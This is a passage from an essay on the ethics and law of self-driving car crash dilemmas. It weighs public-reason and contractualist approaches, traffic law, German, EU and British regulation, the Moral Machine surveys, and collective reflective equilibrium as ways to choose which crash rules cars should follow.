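4. The rules therefore cannot rest on any one of those doctrines. They have to rest on moral beliefs that the citizens share.

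The second step requires public reason, which means that binding rules must rest on reasons that citizens with different moral views can all accept. Rawls called the beliefs these citizens share an overlapping consensus. For example, a Catholic and a utilitarian may both believe that the state must protect life, though they would justify this differently.

Brändle and Schmidt derive rules from shared beliefs using reflective equilibrium, a method that adjusts judgements about cases and general principles until they fit each other. Citizens might believe both that people have a right to travel and that nobody may impose a serious health risk on anyone else. These beliefs conflict because every car journey imposes some risk. Citizens can resolve the conflict in several ways, each of which gives a different system of beliefs, and they should adopt the most plausible system. Surveys such as the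 Moral Machine provide some evidence of what people believe, but Brändle and Schmidt warn that a majority's answers are not enough to justify a law. Existing law is another source of shared principles. Brändle and Schmidt leave out Rawls's original position because a society might not share his faith in it.

They give two main reasons for this approach. The first is that it produces stable rules, which engineers also need. Citizens who see a rule as following from their own sense of justice have no motive to overturn it, whereas a bargain between political factions lasts only as long as the balance of power. The second is that people govern themselves only if they can regard the laws as ones they would have made on reflection.

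Brändle and Schmidt's test applies more directly to justifications for crash rules than to the rules themselves, and they do not list which rules fail it. A government could impose the harm-minimising rule if people of different outlooks had a common reason for it, such as that it made everyone safer, but not on the ground that utilitarianism is true. They imagine a Kantian who cannot in good conscience ride in cars with utilitarian programming. As such cars replaced other transport, this person would find it harder to get around, and nobody could give them a reason they could accept. Some rules would probably fail whatever the argument for them. For example, it is hard to think of a reason for saving an executive before a homeless person that the homeless person could accept.

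### Whether public reason picks one rule

According to Brändle and Schmidt, the result depends on how much a society's members agree on. If they agree on a lot, they may be able to justify quite specific rules, such as one requiring a car in a crash dilemma to keep its direction unless turning would significantly reduce the risk to the worst-off party. In Berkey's cliffside case, this rule would send the car into the wall, because the people on the bus face by far the worst risk. In Leben's case, the car would continue straight into the four pedestrians, as it does under maximin. Brändle and Schmidt offer the rule only as an illustration. People seem unlikely to agree on it, given how consistently they prefer to save the larger group in surveys.

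If citizens have little common ground, Brändle and Schmidt suggest that, as a stopgap, self-driving cars follow roughly the same law as human drivers and majority votes settle the rest. They find this unsatisfying, partly because programmers can't easily translate a requirement such as "anticipatory driving" into code, and partly because software could follow better rules than people can.

A society might also ban the cars, either because it cannot agree on how well the software has to drive or because it agrees that nobody may treat people as objects and concludes that programming a car to distribute risk does that. Brändle and Schmidt add that engineers may be unable to show that a system trained by machine learning follows the values people agreed on. They doubt that any of this would stop the technology in practice.

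Even a society that agrees on many principles may not arrive at one rule. Suppose its citizens all accept that saving more lives is better, and that nobody uninvolved may be killed to save others. A car is about to hit five people who have walked into the road, and it can avoid them only by mounting the pavement and killing one person. A coherent system of beliefs could give priority to either principle. Brändle and Schmidt tell citizens to choose the most plausible system, but they acknowledge that citizens may give different weights to a belief they share. People who weigh the two principles differently will find different systems plausible.

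So a vote would have to decide the hardest cases. It would be better than a vote between private interests, because every option would be supported by a reason that the losers could accept. A rule that protected passengers because they had paid for the ride would not qualify for the ballot. Such a vote gives the legitimacy claim about as much support as it can get when people disagree. It does not support the correctness claim, since two rules with opposite results could both qualify.

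### Traffic law as the contract

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, think American society has already made the agreement that philosophers are looking for. The group consists of Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, and collaborators at Ford, which has a policy of always following the law. They asked whether that policy should apply to a self-driving car that could avoid a crash only by breaking a traffic rule.

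Their answer is that traffic rules are only one part of the law. Courts have interpreted the rules for a century, and drivers also have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure other people on the road. D'Amato and colleagues regard all of this together as the social contract for driving. Legislators and judges have built society's values into it, so a car that follows it meets its ethical obligations as well as its legal ones. They turn it into a set of principles, in order of priority:

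- The car maintains its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may break a traffic rule to avoid an imminent collision if there is no lawful way to avoid it, obeying would do more harm, and nobody else's safety suffers.
- Otherwise it obeys every explicit traffic rule, including speed limits that human drivers ignore.
- Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may choose the option that keeps traffic moving, provided the risk is reasonable. It may pass a double-parked van, for example, if the law allows drivers to cross the centre line to get around an obstruction.

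The second principle comes from the defence of necessity. Florida's standard jury instructions allow this defence when someone broke the law to escape a real and imminent danger that they had not intentionally caused, had no reasonable alternative, and avoided more harm than they caused. A California judge, in a case about reckless driving to a hospital, wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

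### The cyclist and the double line

Suppose a cyclist falls 8 metres in front of a self-driving car travelling at 50 km/h. The road has one lane each way, with a double yellow line that drivers may not cross. Even if the car brakes instantly at 8 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit on a dry road, it will hit the cyclist at about 29 km/h.

If the other lane is empty, the car should cross the line. In Stanford HAI's interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes says of a similar case that the car would violate the traffic code without breaking the law. A Texas appeals court had already said that a driver may prudently leave the lane to avoid a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. The car's planned path, which typically covers about 10 seconds, must also end with the car back within the traffic rules or safely stopped.

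If another car is coming, the self-driving car has to stay in its lane. It brakes as hard as it can and steers as far as the lane allows, but it may well hit the cyclist. D'Amato and colleagues reach this result in a similar example with a pedestrian.

Their principles are stricter than a ban on causing a second crash. They give the car a "duty of care envelope", the smallest distance from other road users that counts as reasonable care, and forbid it to bring anyone new inside. Suppose the car could pass between the cyclist and the oncoming car with a gap of 80 centimetres. With a one-metre envelope, it must hit the cyclist, even if it would very probably have squeezed through, whereas with a 70-centimetre envelope it goes through and nobody is hurt. D'Amato and colleagues warn against making the envelope too large for this reason. But the laws they cite require "reasonable and prudent"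 distances without giving a figure, so an engineer's choice of width could decide whether someone lives.

### Why the car may not kill one to save five

Under these principles, a car may not swerve into one law-abiding person to save five who have stepped in front of it. In the Stanford HAI interview, Gerdes argues that people who follow the rules of the road expect to travel safely, and that it would be wrong to involve them in somebody else's crash. He adds that the software cannot know how the people involved will react or how badly each will be hurt. He also thinks a company whose car took one life to save five would probably face heavy liability, because nothing in the social contract seems to him to allow it.

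D'Amato and colleagues also cite Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that rights limit what anyone may do to produce a better overall outcome. Her position fits their argument imperfectly, because in the 1985 paper they cite, she still thought that a bystander may turn the trolley onto one person to save five.

Like Héder's promise never to swerve, the principles have the main advantage that people know what to expect, and they improve on it by letting the car use an empty lane. They also treat the oncoming driver fairly. But they depend heavily on who caused the danger, and the person who caused it is not always the one who should bear it. A seven-year-old who chases a ball into the road has created the conflict in Gerdes's sense. The car may not risk even a scrape with an oncoming vehicle to save her, because D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm.

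In Berkey's cliffside case, where nobody is at fault, the principles do no better than Héder's promise, because the car is not allowed to deliberately cause one collision to prevent another. They also don't determine what the car should do when two groups have stepped into its path and it can miss only one. D'Amato and colleagues say they have a "tractable solution" to the trolley problem, but these are the cases philosophers find hardest.

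### Rules made for human drivers

D'Amato and colleagues see "no need for new laws". If they are right, a society that has accepted its traffic law would not have to agree on anything else. They also make a good democratic argument for strict compliance with the law. Human drivers often ignore a new speed limit, but if self-driving cars reliably obeyed the law, elected lawmakers would control how the cars behaved.

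But people accepted a set of rules for human drivers, together with the way police and courts apply them. Most speeding goes unpunished, and a police officer can let a driver off. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), by an independent group advising the European Commission, recommended considering when self-driving cars might be permitted to break traffic rules. This suggests the group did not think the existing rules settled the matter.

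Courts also usually judge a driver after the event. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) describes a case that the German lawyer Hans Welzel invented in 1951, in which a railway official diverts a runaway freight car away from a crowded passenger train and kills three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. Kirchmair points out that this judgment is about whether to punish a person who acted in an emergency, not what a legislature should tell manufacturers to program in advance. Society has to choose one action for the software, even if it can forgive a driver for either.

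Existing law can also affect a fleet in ways it never affected individual drivers. Himmelreich notes that US courts base damages partly on the income a victim's dependants have lost, so injuring a rich person costs more than injuring a poor one. No ordinary driver slows down in wealthy neighbourhoods for that reason, but a company could program thousands of cars to do so to limit its liability. It would be responding to the same law that D'Amato and colleagues treat as the social contract.

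Consent to traffic law therefore only partly carries over to software. It plausibly covers the general duty of care and explicit rules such as stopping at a red light, which mean much the same whether a person or software is driving. It covers much less of what engineers have to add, such as the width of the envelope, because drivers, judges and juries used to settle those points case by case, so nobody had to agree on them beforehand.

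### The German code

Several governments have made new rules. Germany began with *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report containing 20 ethical rules. The transport minister appointed the commission's 14 members, who included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of a motorists' club and a consumer federation. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission.

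Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property. Rule 8 says that nobody can standardise a genuine choice between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. Rule 9 deals with crashes that the car cannot avoid, and has four parts:

- The car may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It may not "offset" victims against one another.
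- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The second and third parts seem to conflict, since a car that reduces the number of victims appears to weigh some against others. The Ethics Commission was trying to respect a 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane. The court held that sacrificing the innocent people on board would treat them as mere instruments. The commission argued that programming a car is different, because no one knows at that stage who the victims will be. If the programming lowers every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interests when it is adopted, including those it later kills, much as compulsory vaccination is in everyone's interests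 although it will harm a few people. A member of the commission drew the same contrast in Just Auto, a car-industry publication, saying that the people on the plane are real and identifiable.

This is a contract argument like Harsanyi's, and the court case exposes a weakness in it. The law on hijacked planes was also a general rule, and when parliament passed it, nobody knew who would be on board. If not knowing who the victims will be makes a rule acceptable for cars, it is not clear why it didn't make the law on planes acceptable. The condition that everyone's risk must fall equally is also hard to meet, since people who always drive alone gain less from a rule that favours larger groups.

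The commission relied on the argument only up to a point. It added that nobody may be made to die for others, even if this is the only way to save them. It then allowed that things may be different when several people are already in danger and the car can only limit the number of deaths. It admitted that its members had not reached agreement on this point, and asked for more research.

The commission's position is clearer on pavements. A car may not mount one to save the five people in the road, because the pedestrian there has no part in the danger. The commission also held that the state may not require passengers to give up their lives, so protecting them does not automatically rank below protecting others. But their car must not sacrifice uninvolved people to save them.

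### What became law

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 adopted only some of this. As Kirchmair translates it, the Act requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm, gives human life the highest priority, and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The Act leaves out the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people, and it does not require the car to save the larger group.

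A decree in 2022 added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. If a car can avoid endangering its occupants' lives only by endangering someone else's, it may not treat that person's protection as less important than theirs. This excludes the self-protective rule but leaves open what the car should do when one occupant and one pedestrian are in equal danger.

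EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, contains two very similar provisions. The system may not weigh people's lives by their personal characteristics, and it may not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above the lives of those outside. The regulation has no rule about the number of lives at stake.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a different approach and does not specifically address crash dilemmas. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. Ministers must consult organisations that represent road users, as well as industry, when preparing the statement. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so companies hoping to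 carry passengers sooner, such as Waymo in London, would have to rely on permits for pilot services available before then. The Act's safety standard resembles the one in Brändle and Schmidt's stopgap, and neither governs how the remaining risk is divided among road users. Two fleets could both be safer than a careful driver while one of them put far more of that risk on cyclists.

| Question | German code, 2017 | German Act and decree | EU regulation | British Act | Surveyed opinion |
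|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the car consider age or gender? | No | No | No | No specific rule | Mostly no for gender; divided on age |
| May it put its passengers first? | Not by sacrificing uninvolved people | No | No | No specific rule | Close to evenly split |
| Should it save the larger group? | Perhaps, but no offsetting of victims | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | No specific rule | Yes, by a large majority |

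### Where the law and the public differ

When the Moral Machine's results came out, the German ban on considering age looked like the sharpest conflict between law and public opinion. Later surveys make that conflict less certain, because support for saving the young depends so much on how researchers ask the question. There is hardly any conflict on gender, at least in Britain and the US.

Most people want the car to save the larger group, however researchers ask the question, but none of these laws requires it to. Kirchmair thinks this omission makes the German Act a poor model for other countries. He doesn't think a survey can settle the question by itself, but he sees the results as a reason to doubt the strict German view that human dignity forbids weighing lives against each other. The omission may be closer to public opinion than it looks, though, because Americans are reluctant to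 have a law require such sacrifices.

Bonnefon's complaint that the German commission did not hear from citizens is strongest on the question of numbers. The commission's experts could not agree about it, so they had no settled view to set against the public's fairly clear one. The commission heard from invited specialists in ethics, engineering and data protection, and its members tested experimental cars, but its account of its procedure mentions no survey or citizens' panel.

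The complaint is much weaker when applied to personal features. The usual reason for giving people rights is to protect them from being outvoted, and old people would need that protection if most voters wanted cars to spare the young. A ban on considering age does not depend on the majority's good will, but it can still rest on a belief the majority shares. Many people who would save a child in a particular crash also believe the state should value its citizens' lives equally. Brändle and Schmidt's method would have them decide which of the two beliefs they are more willing to give up.

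Rights do not settle the question of numbers so easily, because people on both sides have them. Most German legal scholars read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a strict ban on offsetting lives. Kirchmair instead relies on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life and obliges states to take reasonable steps against deadly risks. He thinks it does not forbid programming cars to save the greater number, and may support doing so. The five people in the road can appeal to that right just as the one on the pavement can. A legislature could therefore prevent voters from overturning the ban on personal features and still ask them what a car should do when it can save either two people or three, all already in its path.

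## Whether a public consensus can be wrong

Putting a ban on personal features beyond the reach of voters makes sense only if voters can be wrong about whose life a car should save. This is awkward for the correctness claim, which holds that a rule is morally right because it has public acceptance of some specified kind. The main argument against that claim is simple:

1. Majorities have approved of grave wrongs.
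2. If a society's acceptance of a practice made it right, those practices would have been right in the societies that accepted them.
3. They were wrong even there.
4. So a society's acceptance of a practice is not enough to make it right.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, give examples of a consensus that was wrong. The beliefs that women should be subordinate and that white people were superior were once widespread, and in some places almost universal. They add that the Moral Machine never asked about ethnicity or religion. Smaller trolley studies have found that many people put compatriots before foreigners, and that some discriminate by race, class or disability. Savulescu and colleagues think that if most people in a country wanted cars to spare their own ethnic group, the government should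 ignore that preference, however large the majority.

A contract theorist can answer that these were never agreements among everyone affected, since slave-owners did not ask slaves. That answer works for slavery, but not for the belief that women should obey men, which many women shared. Even unanimous agreement can rest on a mistake, such as a false belief about who will soon own the cars. For the correctness claim to hold, the agreement must therefore be informed as well as universal, and no survey about crash dilemmas has found anything close to such agreement.

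Some of today's preferences may be mistakes too. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that people in future may see our preference for humans over animals as a prejudice. That preference had the largest effect in the Moral Machine, and hardly anyone disputes it, but the subordination of women also went almost unquestioned for centuries. Savulescu and colleagues still think that wide agreement across cultures gives a moral intuition some support, as long as nobody has traced the intuition to a bias.

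The argument does not affect the adoption claim, because people can refuse to ride in a car for bad reasons. It weakens the legitimacy claim to a limited extent. Savulescu and colleagues note that a democracy's laws can be legitimate without public support if the public helped make them, for instance by electing the legislators. They think that matching public preferences counts in a policy's favour but is not decisive.

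### Harris's attack on the Moral Machine

The philosopher John Harris made a much angrier version of the objection in "The Immoral Machine" (2020). He calls the survey's designers "Moral Machinists" and reconstructs their reasoning in four steps:

1. Find out what "public morality" would prefer to happen in a crash.
2. Use the findings to claim that the public accepts these preferences, and to persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions.
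3. Presume that the public's agreement gives moral permission to act on the preferences.
4. Conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare or condemn people outside them when this will save the car and its occupants.

Harris thinks that every step fails. In his view, the website collected "ill informed, unconsidered preferences" from people who were in effect playing a computer game. It did not measure public morality, which he says develops slowly through history, art, literature and personal experience. He argues that the third step would fail even with better data, because majorities can be wrong, and he gives Hitler's popularity as an example. He compares the project to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer.

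Harris also accuses the designers of ignoring the law, and cites two English cases. In the first, from 1884, two sailors adrift after a shipwreck killed and ate a comatose cabin boy so that they and a third man could survive. The court convicted them of murder. In the second, judges allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins although the operation would kill the weaker one, but only after long and difficult legal argument. Harris concludes that a mature democracy needs a careful process before it imposes death on an innocent person, and that settling such deaths in advance from a survey is absurdly naive.

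The third step introduces the correctness claim, and Harris is right that this claim needs an argument. But the survey's designers do not endorse it. Paulo and colleagues cite Bonnefon's explanation that the aim was never to use a poll to decide what ought to be done. Harris's description better fits the voting-based system of Noothigattu and colleagues, since a car using that system would act on averaged answers from the website, though only where the law had not settled the matter.

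The flat-earth comparison is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the answers to moral questions, like the shape of the earth, don't depend on what people want. Contract theorists deny this. People's agreement does settle some things, such as what counts as money. The argument from past wrongs is better because it requires no general theory of what morality is, only the judgement that slavery was wrong even where most people approved of it.

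### The replies to Harris

Paulo and colleagues answer the legal complaint by pointing out that laws can change, and that a legislature may listen to the public when it changes them, provided it respects constitutional rights. Some laws are also immoral, so a preference is not wrong merely because it conflicts with a law. Assuming otherwise is circular, since somebody could just as easily say the law is wrong because it conflicts with the preference. This is a good answer to Harris's point about the law, but it does not support the correctness claim, because popularity does not prove that a preference is right.

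Paulo and colleagues also think Harris's two cases show less than he supposes. The judgment about the twins departed somewhat from the old English rule that necessity is never a defence to murder. German law would probably treat the sailors' act as unlawful but excusable, because demanding that they sacrifice themselves would be too much. The sailors also made their decision in an emergency, whereas a regulator makes a policy for crashes that will recur. If the law forbids any choice between victims, a car might have to let two people die when it could have saved either of them. They consider this a serious drawback of keeping the law "blameless". They are surely right about that case, though it doesn't settle which of the two the car should save.

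Harris contrasts the public's unconsidered preferences with informed moral judgement. Paulo and colleagues reply that nobody has shown philosophers to be immune to the biases that sway other people, and that majorities are not likely to be wrong just because they can be. Savulescu and colleagues warn against replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". These are reasons to consult the public as well as philosophers. They do not support the correctness claim, because if both groups can be mistaken about a rule, whether it is right must depend on something other than their opinions.

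The boldest reply is that moral relativism may be true. On this view, whether a moral judgement is true depends on the beliefs, traditions, practices or sentiments of an individual or group. Paulo and colleagues cite the philosopher Thomas Pölzler, who argues that the idea of a single morality that applies to everyone is far more controversial than people think. A relativist could reject the third premise of the argument from past wrongs and say that slavery was right relative to the societies that accepted it and is wrong relative to ours.

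A well-known objection to relativism is that it implies an early abolitionist who said slavery was wrong was mistaken until enough people agreed. It also implies that a pedestrian who objects to a popular crash rule is mistaken. Relativists can soften this implication by appealing to a society's deeper commitments. If a slave-owning society professed human equality, it was violating its own standards, and the abolitionist was right. But then a poll of current opinion does not settle what is right even for that society, since most of its members may not see what their commitments imply. Relativists must also say whose beliefs count when a visitor from one country steps in front of a car in another.

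Paulo and colleagues defend majority opinion only within limits. They would not give the majority a decisive role when it votes against an identifiable minority, as when a population that is 70% elderly votes to save the elderly. They write that if most people, for dubious reasons, wanted cars to kill members of some minority first, "we need to be able to dismiss their preferences somehow". The two main candidate methods are human rights and a procedure for testing public opinion against moral theory.

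### Human rights as a limit

Critics have used human-rights law to argue against programming cars to follow the Moral Machine's results. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life, and Article 14 forbids discrimination in securing the Convention's rights. Rights like these exist partly to stop majorities from giving some people's lives less legal protection than others'. If each country programmed its cars to match its people's preferences, the law would protect old people's lives less where most people prefer to save the young, and children's lives less where most prefer to save the old.

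Courts do not take their standards of conduct from polls. English and Scottish judges traditionally describe the reasonable person as "the man on the Clapham omnibus". In *Healthcare at Home v Common Services Agency* (2014), the UK Supreme Court said that evidence from actual passengers would be irrelevant, because the court itself has to apply the standard. A manufacturer sued for negligence by a victim's family therefore probably could not defend its software by showing that most survey respondents would have chosen the same victim.

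The objection is strong against rules that use gender or social status. Without such rules, people would still have unequal chances of survival, although critics sometimes claim otherwise. If a car just brakes in its lane, someone in the lane is much less likely to survive than someone beside it. Favouring men or executives is unfair because it selects people by gender or status, which neither a lottery nor a rule of staying in lane does.

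Human rights give less guidance on other questions. Lawyers disagree about whether human rights allow cars to save the greater number. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not list age among the prohibited grounds of discrimination, though its list ends with "other status", which could include age. States also treat people differently by age when they pay pensions and issue driving licences. Anyone who thinks a car must ignore age has to explain why saving lives is different from paying pensions. There are good explanations, but they are moral arguments and do not follow from the text of the Convention.

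A contract theorist might consider human rights a better kind of consensus than an online survey, since states negotiated them with far more care, but that consensus has changed too. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 allowed the death penalty, and a 2002 protocol abolished it in all circumstances for the states that ratified it. Someone who thinks executions were already wrong in 1950 is judging the Convention by a standard outside it.

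### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and colleagues propose a method that uses public opinion but allows for its mistakes. They call it "collective reflective equilibrium in practice", because it adapts Rawls's reflective equilibrium. It has four stages:

1. Collect data on what the public thinks a car should do.
2. Screen the data for bias, misunderstanding and unrepresentative samples.
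3. Compare the preferences that remain with several moral theories.
4. Favour policies that have support from both, and submit them to the democratic process.

In Rawls's version, a person may revise a general theory because it conflicts with a firm judgement about a case. Savulescu and colleagues do not revise the theories, because they want an acceptable policy and do not expect to settle which theory is true. Policymakers make the comparison, with help from ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and, where possible, citizens' juries. A policy is better supported the more theories it fits, partly because more people can then accept the reasons for it, and partly because nobody knows which theory is correct.

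The screen should remove answers that depend on the respondent's mood, the order of the questions or irrelevant details of wording. Researchers should make sure people understand the question and have time to think. They should also check whether people do what they say they would. Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do. They suggest using small studies of behaviour to correct large surveys of opinion.

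This last check could backfire with cars. Americans said the harm-minimising rule was more moral but were keener to buy a self-protective car. If sales showed the same preference, correcting people's opinions by their behaviour would favour the self-protective rule. Savulescu and colleagues do not want that, because they think leaving the choice to the market would make everyone worse off. They think a government could offer buyers incentives or even coerce them. Their position is reasonable, but it relies on a moral judgement about which behaviour reveals people's real values and which is merely selfish.

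At the third stage, policymakers dismiss a preference that all or most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. They also dismiss a policy that neither the public nor most theories support. Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no "ready recipe" for a popular preference that some theories support and others reject. They mention the possibility of giving more weight to the theories that better reflect the public's views.

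### Four preferences put to the test

Savulescu and colleagues apply the method to four preferences. Three come from the Moral Machine. The fourth, for saving people without disabilities over disabled people, comes from other research, in which participants always showed this preference, even when the disability was mild. The three theories are Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, and a contractualism in which people choose without knowing who they will be.

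| Preference | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | Against | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | Against | For | Probably for, if the age gap is large | Needs more deliberation |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Dismiss |
| Save people without disabilities | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps for, if the disability is very severe | Inconclusive |

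The Kantian view conflicts with the other two theories and with public opinion on whether the number of lives saved should matter. Savulescu and colleagues think that strict equality would require tossing a coin between saving one person and saving five. One of them worked on a study about scarce places in intensive care, in which only two of 109 participants wanted to toss a coin and the other 107 chose to save the five.

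The same study suggests a compromise on age. Participants choosing between two infants usually saved the one who would live much longer, but they tended to prefer a coin toss when one would live to 40 and the other to 41. By analogy, Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might save a 10-year-old rather than an 80-year-old, but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

A utilitarian would favour non-disabled people only if disability made lives go worse. Savulescu and colleagues note that many disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives, and that most people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled. The public's preference for non-disabled people may therefore rest on ignorance. If so, the screen should remove it before anyone compares it with a theory.

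The method works well on gender, where the theories agree and the public's preference is weak. The other results are less reliable, partly because the Moral Machine's data were screened too leniently. A large sample cannot by itself correct for the site's unrepresentative visitors, though Savulescu and colleagues think it makes them less worrying. Their stronger argument is that different demographic groups had similar preferences.

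Savulescu and colleagues also treat the preference for the young as robust because people who saw pictures and people who read descriptions gave similar answers. But support for saving children changed sharply when Bigman and Gray added an option to treat people equally, and again when Paulo and colleagues replaced that option with concrete rules. If these are irrelevant changes of wording, the preference fails the screen. If they are relevant, somebody has to decide which question the public should answer, and Savulescu and colleagues' description of the screen gives no method for choosing.

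The support for saving the larger group has a different weakness, because it may depend on which version of contractualism is counted. Savulescu and colleagues say that contractualism favours saving the larger group because people behind a veil of ignorance would have a better chance of surviving. That is Harsanyi's reasoning, which weighs survival chances just as a utilitarian would, so the two theories agree. Other kinds of contractualism might not. Leben's maximin algorithm can direct a car into four pedestrians to spare one passenger, and Scanlon's test does not add up different people's complaints. Counting one of these versions instead could change a majority of two to one in favour into a majority of two to one against.

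### A tie-breaker and an engineer's objections

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, adopt the method and use human rights to decide unclear cases. According to Hölzer, they apply this to age, where the surveys conflict with each other and so do the theories. They conclude that the car must ignore age because of the human right to non-discrimination. Savulescu and colleagues had used nearly the same method but left open whether large differences in age should count.

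Hölzer objects that Paulo and Kirchmair do not say how to weigh public opinion against moral theory. They hold that a policy has more support the more it reflects public preferences and the more theories it fits, but the policy the public prefers may not be the one that fits the most theories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rule A has the support of 90% of the public and fits one theory in four, while rule B has the support of 50% of the public and fits three theories in four. If public opinion and theory count equally, A scores 57.5 out of 100 and B scores 62.5. If public opinion counts for 60% of the total, A scores 64 and B scores 60. Nobody has proposed scoring policies this way, but any method of balancing the two requires deciding how much each counts. Savulescu and colleagues do not say how to do this, so policymakers have to decide.

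Hölzer also doubts that the tie-breaker adds an independent moral reason. Kantian ethics already forbids discrimination by personal features, so appealing to a human right against it may count the same consideration twice. This objection has some force, but states have agreed to be bound by a treaty, unlike a theory. Their agreement is a better reason to think a rule legitimate than to think it correct. Hölzer adds that human rights can exclude some policies but may leave several others without giving a basis for choosing among them.

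Hölzer's main criticism, though, is that the book lacks an engineer's perspective. Paulo and Kirchmair present their argument as a dialogue between two fictional professors, and Hölzer adds a third character, an engineer called Technico. Technico wants the screen to cover the realism of the scenarios as well as the biases of the respondents. Paulo and Kirchmair defend trolley cases by setting probabilities aside, which is hard to reconcile with their later advice to policymakers that "probabilities matter".

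Technico also points out that cars can treat people unequally without anyone intending it. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller, and the data used to train the software may contain too few people from some groups. To correct this, developers may have to label the people in their data by group and check how well the software detects each group. A law that forbids cars from considering age in a crash should therefore not stop developers from considering it in testing. Hölzer wants policymakers to decide how much of this inequality to accept, since engineers can reduce but not remove it. The Moral Machine did not cover this, although it probably affects more people than crash dilemmas do.

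Hölzer proposes that cars brake by default. He cites UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically while a person remains ready to take over. It allows such a car to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking, does not cause a collision with anyone else in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. He argues that braking also fits Paulo and Kirchmair's overriding principle of reducing risk. He may be right while cars cannot predict the results of a swerve, but his argument is no objection to consulting the public, because researchers can ask about realistic risks, as Krügel and Uhl did in Germany.

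### Whether the screen decides

A defender of the correctness claim could say that a rule is right if it has screened acceptance. Without a screen, the public can accept a wrong rule. But if the screen is strong enough to keep out every wrong rule, its standards seem to determine what is right, and acceptance adds nothing.

Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, ask whether a survey about whom a car should hit ought to include sadists. Most researchers would want to leave them out, but to recognise a sadist, they must know something about right and wrong before they collect any answers. Anyone who concludes that a majority is prejudiced also needs this prior knowledge.

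Some screening avoids this problem. Researchers can discard answers that change with the order of the questions, explain the risks properly and recruit a representative sample without taking a view on who should die. The preferences that remain are still the public's own, but they can include sincere prejudice. A careful, well-informed and representative majority might still want cars to spare its own ethnic group, and only a moral standard would rule that out.

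Baderin (2017), in *Reflective equilibrium*, gives a reason not to make the moral screen too strong. Philosophers' reactions to cases tend to follow the principles they already hold, so Baderin proposes that the public supply the judgements about cases and philosophers supply the principles. The public's answers can then serve as an independent test of a theory, but not if philosophers throw out every answer their theories reject. Savulescu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using several theories, which often disagree and so leave the public some room. But they prefer theories that moral philosophers take seriously to those that are merely popular, so philosophers still have a large say in how much room the public has.

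More recently, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026) defend the method's legitimacy in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, comparing it with referendums on the question of whether patients' responsibility for their own ill health should affect their treatment. They argue that a referendum does not show people's reasons or the conditions they attach to their views, while surveys, focus groups and citizens' juries can reveal them, and that screening out prejudice makes the result more legitimate. The first point is convincing, but the second is harder to accept from the perspective of a voter whose opinion is screened out, because a referendum at least counts that person's vote, and officials cannot easily reinterpret the result.

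The best reply to the dilemma is that the screen removes rules that would wrong somebody, and the public chooses among the rest. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both acceptable, but once a country has settled on the right, driving on the left there is wrong. Public agreement can therefore make some rules, though not all, the right ones to follow.

The reply works well for everyday settings. Suppose the screen excludes passing a cyclist at less than a metre, because that is too dangerous, and at more than two metres, because that takes the car too far into oncoming traffic. The city then chooses 1.5 metres after a public debate. Passing at 1.2 metres now wrongs a cyclist who was counting on the rule, although it would have been fine if the city had chosen that distance. Unlike the choice between left and right, this choice affects who bears the danger, so cyclists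 who wanted more room may still be unhappy. But losing a fair vote between defensible options gives them a much weaker complaint than being put in serious danger to save a passenger a few seconds.

Screening rules before the public votes works less well for the choice between saving two people and saving three. A strict Kantian screen would remove the rule of saving the larger group, and a utilitarian screen would remove every other rule, so either would leave the public nothing to decide. The public has a real choice only if the screen removes just the rules that every reasonable theory rejects. This limit is sensible, but a rule could still pass and be wrong, because the one theory that rejected it might be true.

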